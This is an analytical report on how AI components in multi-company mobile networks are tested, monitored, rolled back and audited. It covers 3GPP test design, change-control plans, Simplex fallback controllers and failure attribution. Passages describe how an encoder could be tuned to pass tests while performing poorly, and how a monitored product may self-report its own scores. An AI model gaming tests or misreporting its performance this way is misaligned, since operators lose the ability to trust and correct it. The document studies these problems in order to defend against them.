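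The standard decoder will come with a reference encoder, which testers can use to check their equipment. The encoder's correct score is already known, so if it scores low on a particular test machine, the machine must be at fault. 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) record an aim to keep the encoder to 500,000 parameters and 8 million calculations per use, so that phones can run it.

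The size of the decoder was still disputed in May 2026, partly because a larger one would affect companies differently. Apple proposed a larger decoder, which raised the average similarity score by 1.8 per cent in its tests without increasing the phone's workload. The test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz wanted the decoder to be small enough to run on its existing 5G equipment, and its competitor Keysight pointed out that a more complex decoder would affect the response time. The group provisionally chose a decoder similar in size to the encoder and agreed to check whether a larger one would perform substantially better.

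The same meeting settled how much simulated data each company should contribute, and reserved 10 per cent of it for testing. But 3GPP's *WF on NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) leaves many questions for the August meeting, including whether base stations with 64 or 128 antenna ports need a separate model and how to design the performance requirement. So after two years of work, most of the test's decoder had been settled, but the standard a model must meet to pass had not.

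In August 2025, Huawei suggested two kinds of pass mark, according to 3GPP's *Topic summary for NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025). A phone could pass by matching the download speed of the eType II codebook while sending X per cent less feedback, or by beating that speed by Y per cent without sending more feedback. The companies would negotiate the values of X and Y.

### How a phone could pass the test and perform poorly

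One aim of the test design in RAN4's draft is to avoid this outcome. A phone maker could tune its encoder to the test conditions, or the conditions could leave out something that matters in real networks. The group's main safeguard is to test generalisation, meaning whether a model still performs acceptably in conditions that differ from its training data.

The basic method is to run several tests under different conditions without changing the phone's configuration. The conditions could differ in antenna layout, frequency, signal strength, the phone's speed, or whether the phone is indoors or outdoors. A phone would have to reach a minimum level of performance in the listed conditions and not perform much worse in others. By default, the test equipment generates an artificial channel, and the channel type and signal strength stay fixed during each test. RAN4 may also use measurements from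 real networks.

Testers cannot easily guess which conditions matter. In the Nokia and Qualcomm trial, Korpi and colleagues drove a phone to ten places around a large car park and compared models trained on indoor, outdoor and mixed data. The indoor model raised download speeds by an average of 66.5 per cent and the outdoor model by 61.8 per cent, even though the base station's antenna overlooked an outdoor site. The researchers think the outdoor training data came from places with unusually strong signals, which made that model less able to handle noise. Ten locations are too few to draw firm conclusions from a five-point difference, but a test plan that listed only "indoor" and "outdoor" would not have tested for noise.

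The number of tests is also unsettled. RAN4 agreed on at least one test for each capability a phone declares, but the operator China Mobile asked whether a capability meant a whole group of features or each component within it. Testing only the group would require fewer tests but could miss a weak component.

Another gap is that 3GPP plans a performance requirement for at most two data streams, while RAN4 is designing its decoder for up to four. A base station can send several streams to one phone at the same time, and the later ones are harder to compress. In the Nokia and Qualcomm experiment, the similarity score was 0.975 for the strongest stream and 0.665 for the fourth. A phone could therefore meet the requirement even if it handled the third and fourth streams badly.

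### Checking phones after people have bought them

Testing a phone before sale isn't enough, because the maker may later update the encoder, or the phone may encounter channels unlike those in its training data. RAN4 considered both testing each updated model before the phone starts using it and monitoring performance afterwards. It gave priority to monitoring, which would let the network switch a phone back to the ordinary codebook if its AI reports became inaccurate. Nokia's delegates call thorough testing of every update before release "an almost impossible task", although they also suggest automatic checks on the phone.

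Apple proposed both testing and monitoring for major updates, such as a new model design or a large change in the training data, and monitoring alone for minor ones. The testing would take place before the update was used. Apple also wanted phones to run standby models on live data without acting on their results, so that problems would appear before a model went into service. The difference between major and minor updates would need to be defined carefully, because phone makers would save time and money by calling their updates minor.

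Monitoring is also difficult in practice. The Korea Testing Laboratory pointed out that the network may not have the exact time when a new model takes effect, so it could attribute poor results to the wrong version. The laboratory proposed that the phone send a short signal to mark the change.

A harder problem is that the network depends on the phone for the evidence. The phone can send a more exact description of the channel for the network to compare with the decoder's output, but this uses some of the capacity that compression was meant to save. Or the phone can calculate its own score and report it, but then the network has to rely on a figure from the product it is monitoring. In August 2025, 3GPP agreed to introduce an accuracy requirement for such reports, but had not established whether anyone could define or test one.

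### What the demonstrations add

Several companies have shown that separately trained halves can work together on real equipment. In early 2025, Qualcomm connected a test phone containing its encoder to a Rohde & Schwarz tester containing that company's decoder. Rohde & Schwarz's *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements* describes a link with eight transmitting and four receiving antennas, and says both companies trained their models from predefined reference models. Download speed rose by 51 per cent. The arrangement resembled the option in which the test-equipment maker supplies the decoder, although here the two companies cooperated.

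According to Rohde & Schwarz, the comparison was with Type I feedback followed by wideband precoding, which uses one set of antenna adjustments for the whole frequency band. Nokia and Qualcomm used a similar baseline in their trial and found gains of roughly 30 to 100 per cent, with an average of about 60 per cent. Their AI system chose separate adjustments for different parts of the band, so some of the improvement may have come from this finer control rather than better compression. Korpi and colleagues acknowledge this but don't think it was a major factor.

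A later demonstration used a stronger baseline, eType II. Keysight (2026) reports that download speed was more than 40 per cent higher than this baseline in its laboratory test with Qualcomm, which used four data streams.

These results show that the technique can be worth using, but they are weak evidence about compatibility across the industry, because Qualcomm took part in all three demonstrations and cooperated with its partner each time. The best evidence that many companies' models can work together is still RAN4's study, which was a simulation.

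### Two halves that pass and a pair that fails

If RAN4 eventually tests phones with the standard decoder and base stations with the reference encoder, a phone and a base station could both pass and still not work together. In a much simplified example with invented numbers, each message is a single number between 0 and 1, which the base station uses to aim its beam left or right.

1. The reference encoder sends 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right. The standard decoder treats anything below 0.5 as left.
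2. A phone maker's encoder sends 0.4 for left and 0.9 for right. The standard decoder interprets both correctly, so the phone passes.
3. A network vendor trains its decoder only on messages from the reference encoder. The decoder treats anything below 0.3 as left, which is correct for 0.1 and 0.9, so the base station passes.
4. The phone connects to that base station and sends 0.4 for left. The base station aims right.

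RAN4 found that every encoder worked with every decoder, which suggests that such failures may be uncommon when companies use the same data and model structure. Exchanging parameters or datasets would reduce the risk further, since a phone maker could then build an encoder for a particular vendor's decoder. But that encoder might differ from the one that passed the test, and evidence that the pair worked would have to come from the two companies or from monitoring.

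Rival companies have nevertheless made more progress here than on most shared AI functions. They shared data and froze one half of the model while they worked on the other, so they didn't have to reveal the models they plan to sell. They also had a strong reason to agree, because 3GPP won't add the feature to the standard without a test.

The test covers only one link between a phone and a base station. Suppose an operator's energy-saving program turns off half of a base station's antennas at night. The channel description changes size, and every phone in the cell has to adapt its reports at once. 3GPP has ruled out generalisation tests in which network conditions change partway through, so a phone could pass every generalisation test without facing this situation. The phone maker, the network vendor and the test-equipment maker would each have done their assigned work, but none of them would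 have tested the phones together with the energy-saving program.

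## Who checks the system again when a part changes?

The phones and base stations might have passed their tests a year before the operator installed the program that turns off half the antennas at night. Those test results remain correct for a network without that program. Every approval covers only the versions, settings and traffic tested, and becomes less useful as those change. NICT argues that specifications agreed before a learning update may not hold after it, so companies need to keep checking that their systems conform.

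Learning is only one source of change. In the handover loop for the moving train, where four stages have to finish within 100 milliseconds, each of these changes could undermine evidence that belongs to someone else:

| Change | Who makes it | What could happen | Evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | AI developer | It sends more instructions, and some reach a base station that is still executing the last one | The vendor's tests of execution time |
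| New base-station software | Equipment vendor | It averages the signal over a longer period, so the model receives older information | The developer's accuracy tests |
| Changed configuration | Cloud company | It moves the model to a server with a slower chip | The developer's timing tests |
| Shifted traffic | Nobody | A new housing estate pushes a cell past 300 phones | The vendor's tests of reporting time |

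Nobody decides to shift the traffic, so nobody sends a warning, and the operator has to notice the change in its own records.

### One update, from notice to rollback

Suppose the developer retrains the handover model on the summer's traffic and wants to replace version 1 with version 2. The figures are again invented.

The developer has to give notice when it changes the model, because only it knows what changed. A notice of "better accuracy" is of little use to the vendor, which needs to know whether the model will send more instructions.

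The next step is **impact analysis**, working out which earlier claims depended on the changed part. The developer knows the change, the vendor knows what its base stations assume, and the operator knows which other programs share the cells. Only the operator deals with everyone involved, so it has to bring this information together. If the companies have listed their assumptions in written contracts, they can mark each one that version 2 might break. Otherwise they have to rely on their engineers' memories.

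For the retest, the developer can repeat its own tests, and the vendor can feed version 2's instructions to a base station. The operator or a shared laboratory has to test the assembled loop. The vendor may resent the work. If it hosts 20 programs from other companies and each changes monthly, it has 240 updates to test a year.

Only the operator can arrange a **limited rollout**, in which version 2 runs in some cells while version 1 runs in the rest. The operator needs enough handovers to distinguish a real deterioration from chance. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, the number of independent handovers needed on each version is roughly

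n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the old and new failure rates. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent takes about 4,700 handovers on each version, or just over two days if the trial cells handle 2,000 a day. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent takes about 86,000, or 43 days, by which time the developer may have released version 3. The rollout also creates a new combination at the edge of the trial area, where phones pass between cells that run different versions.

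During monitoring, the operator counts dropped calls, the vendor's equipment records when instructions arrive, and the cloud company records processor use. The developer knows best what normal output looks like but can't see the live network unless the operator shares data.

If something goes wrong, the operator can order a **rollback** to version 1, provided the developer or platform provider has kept it. Belter and Głąbowski recommend recording the previous state and a reversal procedure for each action, since some actions are hard to undo. Version 1 may also no longer suit the network. For example, if the vendor upgraded its base stations during the trial, version 1 may be untested with the new software.

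### Agreeing changes in advance

Repeating all of this for every update would be slow. Makers of medical devices have a similar problem, because in the United States they generally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise some future changes together with the device itself. The maker sets them out in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides into three parts:

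- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends and the performance each must achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control the risks.

A change needs no new submission if the plan describes it and the maker follows the plan's protocol. The maker documents the change in its quality system. A plan can also cover a model that updates itself automatically. Releasing a retrained model that misses its pass mark would deviate from the plan, and FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. The maker may skip a planned change without breaking the plan. FDA also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and updates may alter its performance. The guidance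 is not binding. The August 2025 version kept the same three elements (FDA, 2025).

A plan for the handover model might let the developer retrain it on newer traffic from the same railway line, if the model keeps the same inputs, still responds within 40 milliseconds and passes a fixed set of tests with the vendor's base station. A version that also used passengers' locations would fall outside the plan and need the full procedure.

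The operator would take the FDA's place, since it decides what runs on its network, although it would have to enforce the plan through its contracts. It would also have to compare the plans with each other. Suppose one plan lets the energy saver's developer set its limit on the neighbouring cell's load between 75 and 95 per cent, and another lets the load balancer's developer set its wake-up threshold between 70 and 90 per cent. The programs work together with a limit of 75 and a threshold of 90, but with a limit of 95 and a threshold of 70 they can go back to switching a cell off and on endlessly, even though both developers have followed their plans. The operator could prevent this by approving ranges that don't overlap, such as a limit of at most 78 and a threshold of at least 80.

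FDA's approach also depends on the maker controlling changes, which is less certain when the maker builds on another company's model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a supplier may update its AI after the device is on sale. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the maker's own, but sets no policy. A network developer that builds an agent on another company's language model is in the same position and can't promise advance notice of a change unless its supplier does.

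### A simple controller in reserve

Change plans cover a new version before it goes live. Runtime assurance checks decisions while the system runs and switches to simpler control when a check fails. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

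Simplex has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. The module has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable, so engineers add a margin for how far the state can change between two checks.

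Suppose a cell's load must stay at or below 95 per cent, and the simple controller's only remedy is to wake a sleeping neighbour, which takes 30 seconds. If load can rise by at most 0.2 percentage points a second, it can rise by 6 points before the neighbour wakes, so the controller must take over by 89 per cent. If the module checks every 10 seconds, the load can rise by another 2 points between checks. The module should therefore switch to the simple controller at 87 per cent.

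This arrangement is attractive when the AI changes often. The safety proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so the developer can release a new version of the AI without a new proof and without showing anyone the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the simple controller doesn't have to do everything the AI does. A fixed handover rule would be good enough, even if it saved no electricity.

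The weak point in a network is the margin. Engineers can calculate how far an aircraft will move in a second because it has inertia, but a cell's load can jump from 60 to 100 per cent at once if the neighbouring base station fails. The vendor knows how long a cell takes to wake, but only the operator has the records to estimate how fast load can rise, and a new stadium could make that estimate wrong.

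Engineers also disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that focuses verification mostly on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup's safety. The automatic system that stops military aircraft from hitting the ground has a very simple backup, a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

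Simplex began with one system and one pair of controllers, but a network has many controllers that belong to different companies. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the design to systems built from components and connects them with assume-guarantee contracts. Three proposals from 2026 address other parts of the problem in communications networks.

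### Do the assumptions behind a decision still hold?

Belter and Głąbowski want a separate assurance layer between the AI programs and the network. For each decision, this layer would store the action, the assumptions that make it acceptable, and the resources and other programs it depends on. The decision is valid only while the network satisfies the assumptions and the dependencies haven't changed too much.

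In one example, an energy-saving program issues an instruction to shut down a carrier, a block of radio frequencies. The decision assumes that demand will stay low, that the remaining capacity is sufficient and that no other program needs the carrier. Before the shutdown takes effect, another program predicts a surge in demand. The decision was correct when it was made but is no longer valid. The layer changes the instruction from "shut down the carrier" to "reduce its power". It could also have accepted, delayed or rejected the original instruction, or reversed it if the carrier was already off. When two programs conflict, the layer applies the instruction from the one with higher priority, which depends on how critical the service is, how urgent the action is and the operator's policies.

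An AI model doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest four ways to build one. The operator can attach its own rules to each type of action. The layer can record the state of the network when the model made its decision. It can also learn from experience under what conditions similar decisions worked. Where the developer allows access to the model, explanation methods can estimate which inputs mattered. The other three methods don't require that access, so vendors could keep their models secret. They would still have to supply current network data, hold each action until the layer had checked it, and provide a way to undo it.

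When the layer has too little information, it treats a decision as valid only while conditions stay the same. Conditions in a busy cell change constantly, so this rule could delay a large share of decisions until the layer can identify which changes are harmless.

The checks also take time, and deciding, checking and carrying out an action must all fit within the control loop's deadline. In the train example, this leaves only 10 milliseconds for any check. If time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority action and lets the higher-priority one proceed. Belter and Głąbowski have not built the layer or measured its delay, so it is unclear whether it could keep up with fast loops.

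### Did the change work everywhere?

Somebody has to decide that an update succeeded before the operator can remove the old version. This is difficult when each AI agent can see and change only its own part of the network, because a command accepted on one router doesn't show that the next router responded. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system built to make this decision.

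The operator first writes a completion contract, which lists the observations needed to show that the change worked. For a link between two routers, for example, each router has to report the other as its neighbour. The agents make the change but can't declare it complete. A trusted program called the broker collects each observation from the router responsible for it and stamps it with a number that increases after every successful configuration command, so an observation with an old number is out of date. A gate then uses fixed rules to check that every observation is present, comes from the right router, is current and meets the requirement. A language model also reviews the evidence and can block approval, but it can't overrule a failed check.

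Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 recorded sets of commands on live routers in a small test network. The network ended up as intended in 32 of the 45 cases. EvidenceNet reached the right verdict every time. A comparison method that used only the record of commands approved none of the 45 sets, because it had no observations to confirm success.

The researchers then tampered with the evidence in 27 cases by taking it from the wrong router, substituting another record or keeping it after a later fault. EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected all 27, while a method that judged only the content of the observations accepted them all. The researchers also planted 24 visible defects that the fixed rules did not cover, such as one observation that contradicted another. Two language models missed every one, while a simple checker written for those types of defect caught them all. Both models were small,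 and larger ones might do better, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on an AI reviewer to catch a defect that a rule can describe.

Agents also used the evidence to repair three kinds of fault. All nine repairs worked, but each sent commands to all three routers even though only one was faulty. On a network with several owners, such a repair could trigger retests at companies whose equipment had no fault.

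EvidenceNet requires vendors and operators to let the broker run agreed queries on their equipment, and to send every configuration change through its interfaces. It also relies on the answers being accurate, so it would accept false data from a compromised router. Each agent in the experiment controlled only one router, so the tests provide little evidence of how the system would work at large companies with thousands of routers.

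Frequent changes would be a problem too, because any successful command makes all earlier evidence out of date. If collecting the evidence takes a minute and changes occur at random, once a minute on average, the chance of finishing without a change is about 37 per cent. At ten changes a minute, it is about 1 in 22,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest recollecting only the observations that a change could affect, but somebody would need to know all the change's indirect effects.

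### Did the model decide for the right reason?

A retrained model can pass the old tests by relying on a pattern that happens to hold in the test data. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes an "audit-native" network, in which a separate verification agent looks inside the models that make decisions but cannot configure the network itself.

For example, the usual condition for a handover, which 3GPP calls event A3, is that the neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by a set margin. The agent gives the model many situations, some of which meet the condition, and looks for features, or patterns of internal activity, that are strong only when the condition holds. It then removes those features and measures how much worse the model's decisions get. The model passes if its decisions get much worse than they do when the same number of random features is removed,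 and if the damage is mostly limited to handovers. During operation, the agent checks whether the right features are active for each decision and whether the decision follows from them. It repeats the search and the removal test after every update.

The researchers tried those two steps on a small language model that answered questions about recorded 4G signalling. Removing 58 features linked to handovers lowered its accuracy on handover questions from 96 per cent to 0, and on other questions by 8.5 percentage points. Removing random features changed either result by less than 2 points. This is strong evidence that the model's correct answers depended on those features. However, the model answered only 59.2 per cent of all the test questions correctly, and it didn't control a network. The researchers also didn't measure how often a suspicious decision is wrong, so an operator can't yet tell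 how many false alarms to expect.

The audit requires the most from developers, because the agent has to read the model's internal activity during every decision. It also works only for language models, which excludes most of the AI now used in radio networks. Repeating the certification after each update would take substantial resources, and nobody has measured the delay caused by checking live decisions.

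The agent can either raise an alert when too many decisions look suspicious or block each suspicious decision and have the network use the standard 3GPP rule instead. Blocking might remove some of the benefit of the AI. For example, a good model might hand over a phone on a train just before the standard condition is met because it predicts that the train will enter a tunnel, and an audit based on that condition could treat the decision as a fault.

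### Who may order a fallback?

All these designs need someone to decide when to switch to simpler control. NICT notes that no unified standard specifies when the switch should happen or who should order it, although 3GPP has technical mechanisms for it, TM Forum has operational definitions, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight.

The company that first learns of a problem often can't act on it. The developer may hear from another customer that version 2 has a fault, or the cloud company may see processor capacity running short. The vendor's controller can switch within milliseconds, but the operator is responsible for the service. A person can't approve each switch at that speed, so the important decision comes earlier, when someone sets the threshold for switching automatically. Belter and Głąbowski would have the layer act alone when time is short and let the conflicting programs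 negotiate when it isn't.

Letting any company order a fallback may not be safest when the fallback covers a whole region, because thousands of cells would change their behaviour at once. Jiang and colleagues argue that a false alarm loses only the benefit the AI would have brought, which is reasonable for a single handover but less so for a region. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies sudden transitions as one of the main difficulties with Simplex, and deals with them by blending the two controllers' outputs. Blending wouldn't work for handovers, because a phone can't be partly handed over, but an operator could make the change gradual by switching the cells in small groups.

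Companies may also have the wrong incentives. A vendor that sells its own handover program would benefit if its platform kept rejecting a competitor's. An operator might delay a fallback that would raise its electricity bill. To limit both problems, the companies could agree beforehand on what grounds each may trigger a narrow, temporary fallback. The company that triggers it would record the reason, and the operator would decide whether to extend the fallback.

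Someone also has to decide when the AI may take over again. In the traditional Simplex design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper adds a way to return control to the AI and to retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. But the retrained model is a new version, so in a network with several companies, returning control to it would again raise the question of notice and retesting.

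### When the fallback has gone stale

The fallback may be the least tested part of the network, because it runs only when something else has failed. Its fixed rules may predate the current equipment and traffic. The operator may also have removed spare capacity that the AI didn't need but the fallback does. The fallback therefore needs re-verification after each change to the network, just as the AI does, even if the fallback itself hasn't been updated.

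Occasional drills provide little evidence that the fallback still works. Twelve successful monthly drills, if independent, show only that the fallback fails less than about 22 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. Switching 50 different cells to the fallback each night would produce 3,000 trials in two months, though many would take place in similar conditions. Customers in those cells would get slightly worse service during the test.

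Checking the backup's actions during operation, as Mehmood and colleagues do, reduces the need to trust it in advance, but it doesn't help if the last resort is a person. Suppose a network needs manual control once a year and ten teams share the shifts. Each team would face a real case about once a decade, and engineers who joined after the AI took over might never have run the network without it. None of the three proposals from 2026 includes a test of whether staff could still run it manually. An operator could find out by having each team run a few cells by hand on a quiet night, and then handle the load of a real emergency in a simulator.

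## After a failure, can it be shown whose part or whose check was at fault?

When neither the AI nor its fallback keeps the service running, customers lose calls and the companies have to work out why. With good records, they can often tell whose part caused the failure, but they can tell whose check was at fault only if somebody had assigned that check beforehand.

### Records that fit together

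To trace one decision in the handover loop, an investigator needs to know what information the model received, which version was running, what instruction it sent, and when the base station carried it out. In a network with several owners, these facts are in different companies' records.

The times in those records must be comparable. If each company's clock is within *e* milliseconds of the true time, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only when their recorded times differ by more than 2*e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company's log shows work moving to an edge node 40 milliseconds before the operator's log shows its AI raising bandwidth there. If either clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds, the logs don't establish which AI acted first. The order matters because the AI that acted later may have been able to detect the extra load. In a control loop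 that acts every 10 milliseconds, each clock would have to be accurate to within 5 milliseconds.

Timekeeping can also lack a clear owner. An external review of the Australian operator Telstra's July 2026 mobile outage found that wrong date information had spread through the network after maintenance of its timing system. CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage* reports that gaps in ownership and visibility of that system slowed the diagnosis. Such a fault could also put wrong times on the records that investigators need.

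Even with perfect clocks, logs that companies keep separately may be impossible to match. The operator's log might identify a phone and a cell, while the cloud company's identifies a customer account and a job number, with nothing to connect them. One company might record every decision and the other only five-minute averages, which would hide a clash that lasted 30 seconds. Either might delete its records after a week. A developer might refuse to hand over its log because a competitor could use the inputs and outputs to imitate its model.

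The companies could fix most of this in advance. They could give each decision a number, pass the number along with every instruction that follows from it, and record it in every log together with the model version. Their contracts could set how long each company keeps its records and who may see them after a failure. Agreeing on these measures after an outage is too late, because nobody can add the missing numbers to existing logs.

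Someone also has to make sure that no company edits its log afterwards. NICT imagines the network layer one day acting as a third party that automatically records decisions. But the network usually belongs to the operator, which would be a party to many of the disputes. A simpler precaution is for each company to send an independent body a cryptographic fingerprint of its log every day. The fingerprint would expose later changes without revealing the log's contents, although it wouldn't prove that the log was accurate to begin with.

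### Two AIs and one overloaded node

Suppose the records are complete. An edge node had a base load of 50, and the operator's AI and the cloud company's AI each added 30. Whether either AI alone could have overloaded the node depends on the node's capacity.

| What is running | Load | Capacity 100 | Capacity 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load only | 50 | Safe | Safe |
| Base load and the operator's AI | 80 | Safe | Overloaded |
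| Base load and the cloud company's AI | 80 | Safe | Overloaded |
| Base load and both AIs | 110 | Overloaded | Overloaded |

The usual test of causation is whether the failure would have happened "but for" a particular action. If the node's capacity is 100, removing either AI's load prevents the overload, so each AI is a cause. If the capacity is 75, either AI's load alone overloads the node, so neither AI is a cause under this test, even though removing both loads would have prevented the overload.

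Shapley values avoid this result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. To apply them here, imagine adding the AIs to the node one at a time, in every possible order. Let v be 1 if the node is overloaded and 0 if it isn't. Each AI's share is

share of AI i = average over all orders of [v(after adding i) − v(before adding i)]

The AI that comes second causes the overload if the capacity is 100, and the AI that comes first causes it if the capacity is 75. Each AI comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so each gets a share of one half in both cases.

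These shares are less objective than they look. They would still be equal if the AIs had added 45 and 10 instead of 30 each, because the node with a capacity of 100 would still have overloaded only with both. The shares also depend on whom the investigator counts. If the customers who produce the base load count as a third party, each party gets a third when the capacity is 100. When it is 75, the customers get two-thirds and each AI's share falls from a half to a sixth, although the events on the node are the same.

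Subtraction alone can't fill in the table, because the AIs respond to each other. It takes **counterfactual replay**, which means running the incident again with one thing changed. If the operator's AI had been off, the cloud company's AI would have found a load of 50 on the node rather than 80, and might have moved in 55 units of work instead of 30. The node would then have reached 105 and failed anyway. An investigator who only subtracted the operator's 30 units from the logged load would miss this. A proper replay needs the cloud company's program, in the version and state it had during the incident, or a close imitation.

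The number of replays also grows quickly with the number of programs. Twenty programs can be switched on or off in 1,048,576 combinations, and replaying them all at a minute each would take about two years. Investigators can estimate the shares from a random sample of orders, but they still need every company's program.

### Causal shares do not assign the check

Two AIs can have equal shares of an overload for very different reasons. The cloud company may have broken a signed limit on how much work it could move. Or no one may have set a limit, in which case both AIs did what their owners had agreed. Or the operator may have hired a laboratory to test the combined load, and the laboratory skipped the test. The loads are identical in all three cases, so the Shapley shares are too.

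The laboratory isn't in the calculation because it added no load. An investigator could include its omission as a third necessary condition, giving the laboratory and each AI a one-third share. But the vendor could also have built a limit into the node, and the operator could have set an alarm at a load of 90. Including those omissions too would shrink everyone else's share. To decide which omissions count, the investigator has to know who had the duty to check, which a replay can't show.

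### Can software find the culprit?

Researchers have started to automate the attribution of failures, mostly for teams of AI agents built on language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 such systems. For each failure, annotators recorded which agent was responsible, the step where it went wrong, and why. The best method tested identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

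The models in that test are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists later methods, including one that turns a flat log into a graph of causes. But higher scores on this kind of benchmark would not show that fault can be traced in a network, because the software in the test had a log of the whole team's work, whereas an operator investigating an outage may have only its own logs.

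A failure may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises two large benchmarks, TracerTraj (2,500 entries) and Aegis (9,500 entries), for allowing only one answer per failure and for using labels from automated pipelines, which may be unreliable when the logs are complicated. The paper instead uses expert annotators and accepts that more than one attribution can be valid. This suits networks better. When the energy saver and the load balancer kept switching a cell off and on, it was reasonable to blame either program's threshold, but a benchmark with a single label would have marked one of those answers wrong.

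*Closing the Responsibility Gap in AI-based Network Management* (Figetakis and Refaey, 2025) proposes an audit system that identifies which company's AI changed the network and gives each AI a numerical score for responsibility. Passive nodes between the vendors would collect data from all of them, which would avoid some of the problems with separate logs.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with three management agents, which controlled two, four and two of the network's eight elements. At each step the simulation randomly picked one agent and raised or lowered the resources of its elements. An auditing program saw only the resulting changes in the network and had to identify the agent responsible. Its best version was right in 96 of 100 tests, while random guessing would be right in about 33. A separate model classified the network's condition as poor, normal or good with 83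 per cent accuracy, and the researchers used its internal weights to calculate the responsibility scores.

The 96 per cent is a good result, but the problem was easy. Only one agent acted at a time, so the test included no joint failures like the one on the edge node, and all the tests used the same arrangement of agents and elements. An ordinary log of who sent each command would have identified the agent every time. Because the scores measure how much an agent's elements affect users, an agent that controls important equipment will score highly even if it has done nothing wrong.

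Figetakis and Refaey also argue that AI agents which cause harm should be culpable, rather than the network as a whole. But the York group holds only people and organisations morally or legally responsible.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

Emergency calls failed at the Australian operator Optus on 18 September 2025. AI did not cause the failure, but the case is useful because Optus and its contractor had divided the checking between them, and a detailed public record shows what each missed.

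Optus paid Nokia to run much of its network operations, partly from Chennai in India. The two companies were upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network, and had finished 15 without trouble. The sixteenth was at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia. At about 12.30 am, engineers locked a gateway that carried calls, to isolate it for the upgrade, without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but 455 of 605 attempted calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed over almost 14 hours. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal triple zero outage*. Slashdot's *Ten Mistakes Marred Firewall Upgrade At Australian Telco, Contributing To Two Deaths*, citing The Register, gives the later figure of two.

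Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced Australian executive, and published it that December. Schott found at least ten mistakes. The account below follows the trade newspaper CommsDay's summary, which the telecommunications society TelSoc republished.

| Stage | Optus | Nokia |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Some engineers missed key meetings. The change request told Nokia to lock the gateway but didn't clearly tell it to divert traffic. | Chose a procedure from 2022 that didn't automatically include the diversion. |
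| Review | Didn't reply when Nokia said the work would go ahead that night. | Three peer reviews missed the omission. Nokia rated the change "no impact", so it bypassed a deeper engineering review. |
| First alerts | Opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was the cause, but nobody investigated. | Dismissed an alert as a side effect of the work. |

The gateway didn't need to be locked. None of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved a lock, but an Optus engineer asked for one "to err on the side of caution". The lock made the change riskier because only a locked gateway needs a diversion. The companies also split the work across two nights, which left the gateway locked for about 14 hours instead of six.

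Optus also missed later signs of the fault. Checks after the change showed more calls failing, but the engineers didn't notice. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls as a national total, which hid the failures in particular states. From 10.13 am, five customers told the call centre that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but staff working from a script escalated none of the complaints. Optus tested an emergency call only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1.31 pm. The same test straight after the lock might have exposed the fault within minutes.

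Another company's records would not have helped. Telstra answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, and 66 of the affected callers reached it through another operator's network. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra could not distinguish these extra calls, spread over three regions and 14 hours, from normal variation, and that it saw no noticeable drop in calls from Optus.

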